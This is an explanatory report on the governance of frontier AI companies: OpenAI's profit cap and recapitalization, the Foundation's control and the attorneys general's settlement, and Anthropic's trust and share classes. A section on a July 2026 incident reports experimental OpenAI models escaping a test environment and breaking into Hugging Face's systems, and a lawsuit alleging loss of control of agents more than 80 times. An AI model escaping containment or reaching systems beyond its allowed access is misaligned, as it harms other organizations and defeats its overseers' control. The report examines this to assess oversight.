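| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
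| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Ordinary shares pay the nonprofit more in moderate outcomes because it gets 26 cents of every dollar, starting with the first. Under the limit, it gets nothing until everyone else has received C, and then it gets every further dollar. The limit therefore left the public very little if OpenAI became only a large, successful company, and nearly everything if it came to own a significant part of the world economy.

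A smaller C would make the new deal look worse for the nonprofit. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the caps added up to about $272 billion, close to the total in the documents Kahn described. With that total, the nonprofit would get more under the caps than under the new deal once the company was worth more than $368 billion. At the $500 billion valuation implied by the deal, the caps would have entitled it to $228 billion, but it got shares worth $130 billion.

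That comparison is probably too harsh. Each new investor raised C, and the reported increases of 20% a year would have raised it further. If C had reached $370 billion, 26% would have been an even exchange at a value of $500 billion. Investors might also have paid less for a company that still limited their returns. But the 26% can shrink as OpenAI sells more shares, just as C would have grown under the old arrangement. OpenAI says Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5%, rather than 27%, without the recent funding rounds.

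A company's price reflects an average of its possible futures, and on average the nonprofit does better with the cap than with shares. Suppose OpenAI has a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth $200 billion, with C at $1 trillion. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets nothing nine times out of ten, but its average is 10% of $9 trillion, or $900 billion. With shares, its average is 26% of $1.18 trillion, or about $307 billion. The cap gives the higher average unless the chance of the $10 trillion outcome is below about 0.8%. People who think AGI is likely to make OpenAI extremely rich should therefore think that the nonprofit sold its claim for too little, while people who expect AI to be a more normal business have reason to approve of the exchange.

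OpenAI can reply that this assumes it would have done equally well with or without the limit. Removing the limit lets it raise more money, and it might otherwise have fallen behind its rivals. If its chance of reaching $10 trillion were 1% with the limit, the new money would only have to raise that chance to about 1.5% to make the shares worth more on average, which seems quite possible. But if its chance was already 10%, the new money would have to raise it to about 33%.

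The shares can also provide money sooner. Taylor stresses that the nonprofit can now raise large sums before AGI arrives. It can sell shares or borrow against them, whereas its old claim might have paid nothing for decades. Money to protect hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks is much more useful before the attacks than after OpenAI has paid off its investors.

The recapitalization restored a little of what the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had lost in extreme outcomes. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would then be worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The Foundation's tax filing valued its rights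 to further shares at about $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

If the Foundation's warrant works like an ordinary one, its value rises gradually above the threshold. Suppose a share costs $100 today and the warrant lets the Foundation buy one for $1,000. If the price is $1,100 after 15 years, the warrant is worth $100, or one-eleventh of a share. At $2,000, it is worth half a share, and at $10,000, nine-tenths. It can never be worth more than one share, so the warrant can raise the Foundation's percentage only up to some maximum, whereas under the limit the nonprofit's percentage kept rising toward 100%. With C at $1 trillion and a company worth $10 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to 90% to match what the limit would have paid.

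## Has nonprofit control kept OpenAI to its mission?

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through a separate class of stock that carries the right to choose the company's directors. Its 26% of the shares would not be enough on its own, because other stockholders own almost three times as much. The right to choose directors lets the Foundation replace the people who run OpenAI. But the one time its board dismissed a chief executive, he returned within five days.

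### The dismissal of Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's investors had no vote, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no details.

Nobody had the legal power to reverse the board's decision to dismiss Altman, but employees could leave. Obsolete's *OpenAI Admitted its Nonprofit Board is About to Have a Lot Less Power* reports that Altman threatened to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft and that about 90% of the staff signed in support of him. The board risked controlling a company with almost no employees. It took Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

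People disagree about why so many employees signed. A sale of employees' shares to outside investors was under way at the time, and one former employee who signed told Obsolete that people had "millions of dollars on the line". The same person said many other signers did not really trust Altman but expected the company to collapse if they didn't sign. OpenAI's lawyers say there is no evidence that employees acted only for money. The profit cap did not remove this conflict of interest, because it still left employees with valuable stakes.

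It is hard to tell from the episode whether Altman's return hurt the mission, because the board never showed publicly that he had put it at risk. The episode is better evidence about the limits of a board's power. Directors who halted a dangerous model might also face a threat of mass resignation, especially if the delay cost employees money. They would probably have a better chance of enforcing the halt if they explained the danger to the staff first.

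### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors reportedly became wary of the nonprofit's power after the crisis. In 2024, OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees, Nobel laureates and a coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups opposed the plan, and Musk asked a court to stop it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware mattered most because they supervise charities in the states where OpenAI operates and is incorporated, and they could have blocked the change.

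On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. SoftBank had the right to take back $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed, but its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" for SoftBank. He may have cared more about ending the profit cap than about control, but his response also suggests that SoftBank did not expect the nonprofit to interfere much.

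The new plan still weakened the directors' duty to the mission. The old company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged that directors of a PBC must balance the mission against stockholders' interests. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who balanced them badly, but directors in office would still owe part of their duty to investors. Tyler Whitmer, the Not For Private Gain lawyer, told Obsolete that the power to hire and fire directors was "a far cry" from the direct control the nonprofit had at the time.

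### Who can overrule whom

The attorneys general negotiated for nearly six more months and recovered part of what the new plan would have lost. In an agreement signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) set out its conditions for not objecting to the recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions.

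The Foundation holds the company's Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and a power to remove them. Not For Private Gain points out that the power to remove directors is not exclusive. A director could therefore be removed without the Foundation's consent, but only the Foundation could appoint a replacement.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
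| Who is chief executive | The company's board | The Foundation, by replacing the directors |
| Whether to release a model | The company | The Foundation's safety committee, by halting the release |
| Whether to sell the company or change its mission | The company's board | The Foundation, by refusing its written approval |
| Whether to give up the Class N stock | The Foundation's board | A court, if an attorney general sues successfully |

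On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Suppose extra tests would delay a model by two months and cost the company $3 billion in revenue. An ordinary PBC's board would weigh the $3 billion against the value of the tests, while OpenAI's board may consider only whether the delay serves the mission. A director could still argue that OpenAI needs the $3 billion to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead serves the mission. OpenAI also has not said publicly what it counts as "safety and security", so it is unclear whether the rule covers, for example, a cut in the safety research budget.

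The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He is not a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings, and the company must give him the information its directors regularly get. The company must also give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

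The agreement does not make this control permanent, because the Foundation's board may give up its Class N stock. The board must give Bonta 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but he has no veto and would have to go to court to stop the change. Selling shares to the public would not automatically end the Foundation's control, since the company generally needs the Foundation's written approval to issue new stock that votes on directors, but new investors might press for that approval.

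### Two delays and eleven directors

When the attorneys general accepted the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

There is now some evidence from Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. The committee received its powers in September 2024, so the delays may have come before the settlement. The company may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the delays mattered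 little to it. A long delay that the company's managers opposed would be a much harder test.

Most of the Foundation directors who would have to insist on such a delay are also directors of the company. The Foundation has 11 directors, and until September 2026 Kolter was the only one not on the company's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, became the second when he joined on 9 September. His appointment met the settlement's requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review marking the settlement's first anniversary, counts the other nine on both boards. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four of those nine to overrule a company decision, and those four might have helped make that decision as company directors.

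Shared directors have an advantage because they know the business and are less likely to surprise its staff as the board did in 2023. But they have to keep two sets of duties separate. The settlement requires them to take annual training on this, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide.

Some directors also have financial ties to OpenAI's business. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the settlement, and Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own stakes in Cerebras. The report values Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These stakes give directors reasons to want OpenAI to grow quickly, though they do not prove that anyone put personal gain first. The settlement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but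 the company's board decides which directors meet that requirement.

### What the July 2026 incident shows about oversight

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain calls this the most significant test yet of OpenAI's governance. By its account, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the model tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

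These were safety decisions, but employees made at least some of them, and the rule about considering only the mission applies to the company's directors. The power to halt releases did not help either, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also has authority over model development, but it can intervene only in what it knows about. Kolter receives the information the company gives its directors, which is of little use if staff have not told the directors about a decision.

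The public doesn't know whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Without any, they would depend on the company to tell them what it was doing wrong. At the trial in May, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his whole view of the Foundation's role.

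Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, so the incident is poor evidence that nonprofit control works worse than other structures. It does suggest that a committee of directors offers limited protection against mistakes staff make during testing.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, and in August it announced new safeguards and steps to slow its training. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Evaluators inside the company could learn things the committee would otherwise miss, so it matters whether the committee sees their findings before OpenAI acts on them.

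### How critics and officials judge the first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain went through 20 terms of the settlement and judged how well OpenAI had kept each one.

| Judgment | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's power over directors; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; the committee's approval right |
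| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 | Reducing risks to teenagers; setting up board committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the nonprofit; the annual report |

The reviewers had opposed the restructuring yet identified no definite breach, which counts in OpenAI's favor. But "presumed compliant" often means only that nothing suggests a violation, because OpenAI has not published the contracts or details needed to check. Christiano's appointment has since resolved one of the two undetermined terms.

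The annual report could fill some of these gaps. Delaware law requires a PBC to report to its stockholders only every two years, but the settlement requires OpenAI's company to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. OpenAI had not published a report by early September 2026 and appears not to have done so since, although the first anniversary passed in late October. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to define "safety and security", describe each time the committee used its powers, and confirm that those powers would survive a stock listing.

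The critics' strongest complaint about OpenAI's own policies concerns its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was devising these safeguards as it went along, without first updating the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also says OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments, including some on loss of control (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

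Officials were optimistic at first. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said in October 2025 that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions he had secured ensured that OpenAI would prioritize safety.

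On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the July attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The settlement had already entitled his office to quarterly meetings and timely information, so if he is right, his office did not learn enough from those meetings.

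OpenAI disputes these allegations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit could have led to a ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned its original promise. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. He said OpenAI and its leaders broke that duty and unjustly enriched themselves by building a for-profit business on a charity. OpenAI answered that Musk, who owned the rival company xAI, was trying to hurt a competitor, but his complaint could be valid even if that was his motive.

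The trial ended in May 2026 with a finding that Musk had sued too late. The law sets deadlines for lawsuits partly because evidence disappears and people make plans assuming that old decisions will stand. OpenAI had announced its for-profit company in 2019, five years before Musk sued.

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI made the promise Musk described, or whether it broke it, so neither side can treat the finding as a judgment on whether OpenAI has kept to its mission. If Musk's appeal succeeds on timing, a court would still have to decide both questions.

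The trial did make useful evidence public, including Kolter's testimony. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that during the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the settlement. The coalition had to ask him because it was not a party to the agreement.

### Who can enforce a promise to humanity?

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, the Delaware Department of Justice identifies them as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has a similar role for charities that hold assets there. He can also enforce his agreement with OpenAI in a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end that agreement without his consent.

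Stockholders can sue a Delaware PBC's directors for failing to balance the public benefit against other interests, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, a 2% stake was worth $10 billion. Once a company lists its stock, $2 million worth of shares is enough. A listing would make it much easier for a group of concerned investors to sue, though most investors buy shares to make money. In May 2025, Obsolete reported that legal scholars could not find any case enforcing a PBC's public benefit.

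A court may hear a donor's lawsuit, as it did Musk's, but OpenAI now raises its money from investors rather than donors. The Foundation can replace the company's directors without going to court, but nine of the 11 members of the Foundation's board are also directors of the company.

That leaves humanity relying mainly on two state officials. Bonta's suit shows that one of them will act, but it invokes California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no charitable mission. Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money meant for the public.

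Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, who also have local interests to consider. The first term of Bonta's agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the agreement's preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue for the state. The girl in Azerbaijan is one of the beneficiaries, but she cannot vote for either attorney general. If both decided not to sue, she would have no clear way to enforce the promise herself.

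## Do Anthropic's trust and other company structures change what companies do?

Two state attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promise to humanity because a charity controls the company. Anthropic has no controlling charity, so no attorney general represents humanity in its affairs. It relies instead on the law for public benefit corporations (PBCs) and on a trust that elects most of its directors.

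### What the law requires of a PBC

Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation be careful but seldom forces them to be. Its test of whether they have properly balanced stockholders' interests against everyone else's is lenient. A decision passes if the directors informed themselves, had no personal interest in the outcome, and didn't choose something that nobody of sound judgment would approve. If a new model would earn $2 billion but might also help some criminals, a board could legally release it or hold it back.

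Only stockholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and Anthropic's listing cut the stake they need from 2% of the shares to $2 million worth. The share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so a 2% stake was worth $30 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. The change might help someone like McRitchie, who lost his case against Meta because its directors owe him no duty as an owner of other companies. Directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic must consider harm to the rest of the economy, so he could at least argue that they had ignored it.

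The directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the public, so members of the public can't sue them for neglecting humanity. Someone injured by a model can still sue the company for that injury, as she could any other company. The rule has a practical reason, which is that Anthropic affects so many people that, if the public could sue, some would sue to stop a release while others sued to speed it up.

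Stockholders can also vote to end a company's PBC status if its board proposes the change. Delaware used to require a two-thirds majority for this, but since 2020 an ordinary majority has been enough unless the company's charter requires more. The people who control a PBC's board and enough of its votes can therefore end its public benefit commitment.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It had sold them for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had estimated two days earlier, and the public ended up with about 6% of the company. At the same time, Anthropic sold $26 billion of nonvoting stock to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

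Anthropic has five classes of stock, and its October prospectus and November amendment divide the powers among them in almost identical terms.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, other investors and the public | Yes | Together, 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
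| F | A company that the seven founders own | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders' majority comes from a single Class F share, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the Class A stockholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

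Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the purpose of such control as helping to shield the founders from outside stockholders. Founders could use it to outvote impatient investors who opposed a costly safety decision, but they would be just as able to outvote investors who objected to a reckless one.

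The trust is much more unusual. It is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit named people, and its aim mirrors the company's. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic chose the first trustees, who then began choosing their successors. Each serves a one-year term, which the trustees can renew. The company and long-standing stockholders with enough shares can sue to enforce the trust. Members of the public can't, so they have no more power over the trust than over the PBC.

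Four of the five trustee positions are filled. Neil Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None of them became known for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety among the trust's areas of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Such trustees may be good at spotting a conflict of interest or a weak argument, but they would need expert help to challenge the company's engineers over whether a model was hiding its abilities.

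### The seventh seat

Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the directors who will make up a majority of the company's seven-seat board. But the Associated Press reports that the trust elects only three directors by itself, and that stockholders elect another three in a vote the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

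The two accounts are compatible. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus and counts four directors for the trust, one of whom needs an additional approval. The word "generally" allows for that exception. The trust elects a majority, but it needs the other side's agreement to choose the last member of that majority.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose or recommend candidates for a listed company's board. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, and Anthropic says it is considered one. The exemption allows founders who run the business to sit on the committee that can block the trust's choice.

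Because removal also needs the committee's consent, the seventh director should be the hardest to dismiss. The trustees can replace their three directors and the founders can replace theirs, but neither side can remove the seventh alone. That could make the seventh director an independent judge of disputes. But the founders could reject any candidate they didn't expect to be sympathetic, and the trustees might accept a compromise to avoid leaving the seat empty.

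*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board before the listing. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. This left the trust with three of six directors for more than four months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties, so those three could not have stopped him without help. The episode is small, but it shows that the trustees let their majority lapse when they could have restored it.

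### A release that the trustees oppose

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that finds software flaws far better than any model on sale. Its managers want to release it at once. The trustees want a three-month delay so that hospitals and banks can repair their systems first.

The delay would cost Anthropic more than $7 billion in sales if it set the company back one quarter of growth at its recent rate. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts growth over the previous quarter at about 45%. Anthropic also has to pay about $70.7 billion under contracts in the year after September 2026, by Zinner's account. That is nearly $6 billion a month, slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter. It could still afford to wait, because it raised about $117 billion in November, after costs, so the dispute would be about how much profit to give up, not whether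 the company survived.

1. **The managers go ahead with the release.** The trustees can advise against it, but they can't forbid it. The prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Under the original agreement, they could demand any information they reasonably needed, although the company could withhold some, such as customers' confidential data. The managers prevail.
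2. **The trust's directors take the dispute to the board.** A board can overrule its managers. The three directors whom the trust elects alone vote for the delay, and the three whom stockholders elected vote for the release, so the seventh director decides.
3. **The seventh director votes for the release.** The trustees can replace any of their own three directors, but that gains them nothing if all three already agree with them. To replace the seventh, they need the nominating committee's consent, which the founders have every reason to refuse. The release goes ahead.
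4. **The seventh director votes for the delay.** Now the trustees win. The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove directors whom the trust elected. They would have to persuade the seventh director to change sides or try to change the rules.
5. **Someone goes to court.** A stockholder with $2 million in shares could challenge either decision, but a judge would probably accept both if the directors had studied the evidence. The trust's single share has no claim on profits, so the trustees would probably not meet the $2 million test themselves. The hospitals could not sue over the balance at all.

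This assumes that the dispute reaches the board before the release. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he has not seen any explicit requirement that Anthropic's managers defer to the board on such decisions. The trustees get advance notice of some important actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but letting customers use a model over the internet may not count as a transfer. Directors could close this gap by voting now to require the board's approval for certain models, which would not require any change to the company's stock.

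A director elected by the trust has to use his own judgment about what is best for the company and its mission, rather than follow the trustees' instructions, and he might favor the release. The trustees could replace him, but Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that this takes effort, and that they "may not be able to remove a majority". The trustees probably have the most influence when they choose a director, years before any particular dispute.

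### Changing the rules

The founders could also try to take away the trust's powers. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that they can overrule the trust if employees join them. Popular AI says employees' Class E stock gives them a vote on specified protections, which fits that conclusion. If Mowshowitz is right, employees would decide whether the founders won a lasting conflict with the trustees.

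This resembles what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when staff forced the board to take Altman back by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote on some matters, which they could use to defend the trust, perhaps without having to threaten anything. But most employees also have a financial interest in the company and would make less money if the trust kept delaying products.

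The trust's designers let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent, as protection against trustees who misused their power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about an earlier charter, quotes one route that required 85% of the general votes, excluding the trust's own. If that threshold still applied, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes in addition to their own 50.1% of the total. The charter in force in October contained no such override, so loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public at the time, so outsiders could not tell how many votes it would take to remove the main safeguard.

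The balance will also change when founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, Class A stockholders will control the vote for three directors. The founders' hold on the nominating committee will probably end too, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. But if investors' directors controlled the committee by then, the trustees would need the investors' approval, rather than the founders', for the seventh director.

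### Pressure from companies that can't vote

After the November sales, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4%, before a small reduction for extra shares sold to the public. Their Class N shares give them no vote on general matters. Zinner counts five existing suppliers of chips or computing capacity to Anthropic among the seven companies that bought stock privately in November.

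Investors can influence Anthropic through contracts instead. Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google later paid about $10 billion for stock, which left $10 billion of conditional financing available. A three-month delay, for example, might cause Anthropic to miss a target and lose access to some of this money. Every director would have to consider that, including those the trust elected.

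Zinner points out that holding such rights doesn't prove a supplier has used them to press for anything. Lenders normally want some assurance that a borrower can repay. But conditions like these can make a safety decision more expensive even if no one at Google expresses an opinion about it, and no class of voting stock can prevent that added expense.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

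Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google DeepMind is now part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation with no trust or duty to balance profit against a public benefit. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of its votes through special shares, so they too can resist outside investors. In the invented dispute, Google DeepMind's managers would face no trustees or trust-elected directors, but they would still have to persuade Alphabet's executives, who have a huge existing business to protect from scandal and lawsuits.

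Elon Musk's xAI shows how easily a company can stop being a public benefit corporation. Musk set it up as one in Nevada in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, the same year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change took more than a year to become widely known. xAI had no independent trustees to object, and its users had no right to a say. Anthropic's founders would find it harder to do the same, because the board would have to propose the change, and the trust elects a majority of the board.

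Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever cofounded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, tries to avoid commercial pressure altogether. In its founding statement, it promised that its business model would leave safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The company planned to build safe superintelligence as its first product and sell nothing before then. With no quarterly sales to protect, it would be hurt much less by a three-month delay than Anthropic would. But it had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, and its investors will want a return eventually. Its leaders can change the plan more easily than they could change a charter, and the founding statement included no trust, profit cap or outside vote to restrain the company once it has something to sell.

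### Do different structures lead to the same decisions?

According to a chapter on "amoral drift" in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), such structures fail because of stakeholders with large claims on future profits. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the phrase earlier for a problem with takeovers. Suppose a factory is worth $100 million but would be worth $120 million if its owners let it pollute. A buyer can offer $110 million, start polluting and gain $10 million. Each small stockholder may sell even if he dislikes pollution, because his own refusal wouldn't stop the sale.

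Anthropic has largely closed that route, since nobody can buy control of the company on the stock market. Any drift would probably have to begin with the founders and employees. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. A decision that raised the share price by 10% would make each founder about $2 billion richer, or $400 million richer if they had already given away the 80% they have pledged, while the trustees would gain nothing. The chapter's theory predicts that in a dispute over a profitable release, the founders would favor the release more than the trustees would. The founders also have more say than the trustees over the seventh director.

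Money may explain less than this suggests. Someone with $4 billion has little use for another $400 million, and founders who wanted only wealth could have refused to pledge most of it. They might press for a release because they sincerely believe Anthropic has to stay ahead to make AI safe. An outsider would struggle to tell that belief from greed, because both lead to the same vote. The founders could still hold that belief under a structure that removed every financial interest.

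Lévesque, writing for the AI Now Institute in November 2026, finds that companies with different structures all end up pursuing their financial interests. The history of these structures supports this. OpenAI replaced its profit cap with ordinary shares, xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation, DeepMind failed to win independence, and Anthropic gave its founders a kind of control that founders have at many technology companies. All of them needed more money than donors could supply, and investors could take their money elsewhere.

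It is harder to show that the companies' decisions have converged too. There are only a few frontier companies, and they differ in size, leadership and products as well as legal form, so no comparison can isolate the effect of a trust. The most useful cases are decisions that cost a company a lot of money, as its leaders expected, and that an ordinary company in its position would probably not have made. Crediting the structure would also require some sign that trustees or independent directors affected the result.

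Anthropic has made at least two decisions that pass part of this test. In September 2025, it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4%. In February 2026, it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labeled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened much more business than the contract.

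These cases count against a strong version of the convergence claim, that a frontier company always chooses the money. They are weaker evidence that the trust made a difference. Amodei defended both policies in public, and there is no public sign that the trustees had to push him. The refusal also brought the company new users, so its final cost is unclear. OpenAI, which also has a special structure, reached an agreement with the Defense Department within hours, but said it had kept similar limits. The two companies' leaders may explain the different outcomes better than their charters.

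Ordinary corporations sometimes turn down money too. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Pressure from staff can therefore be enough to make a company give up revenue, even without a trust. But Google dropped its promise in 2025, and nobody outside its management had the power to hold the company to it, so a lasting structure might still be valuable. Anthropic has also weakened some of its safety commitments, and its trust did not prevent that, though the trustees may have agreed with the change.

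Disagreements would be better evidence. If the trust's directors outvoted the founders and delayed a major model while rivals released similar ones, the structure would clearly have changed what the company did. A record of objections that the managers accepted without a vote would also help, because a credible threat of being outvoted can be enough to change their decision. Companies rarely publish this information. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "really hard to know how well a company is governed." Gadinis expects Anthropic's listing to help, since investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. But investors will mostly ask about decisions that affect the share price, so a warning from the trustees that the managers ignored might never come up.

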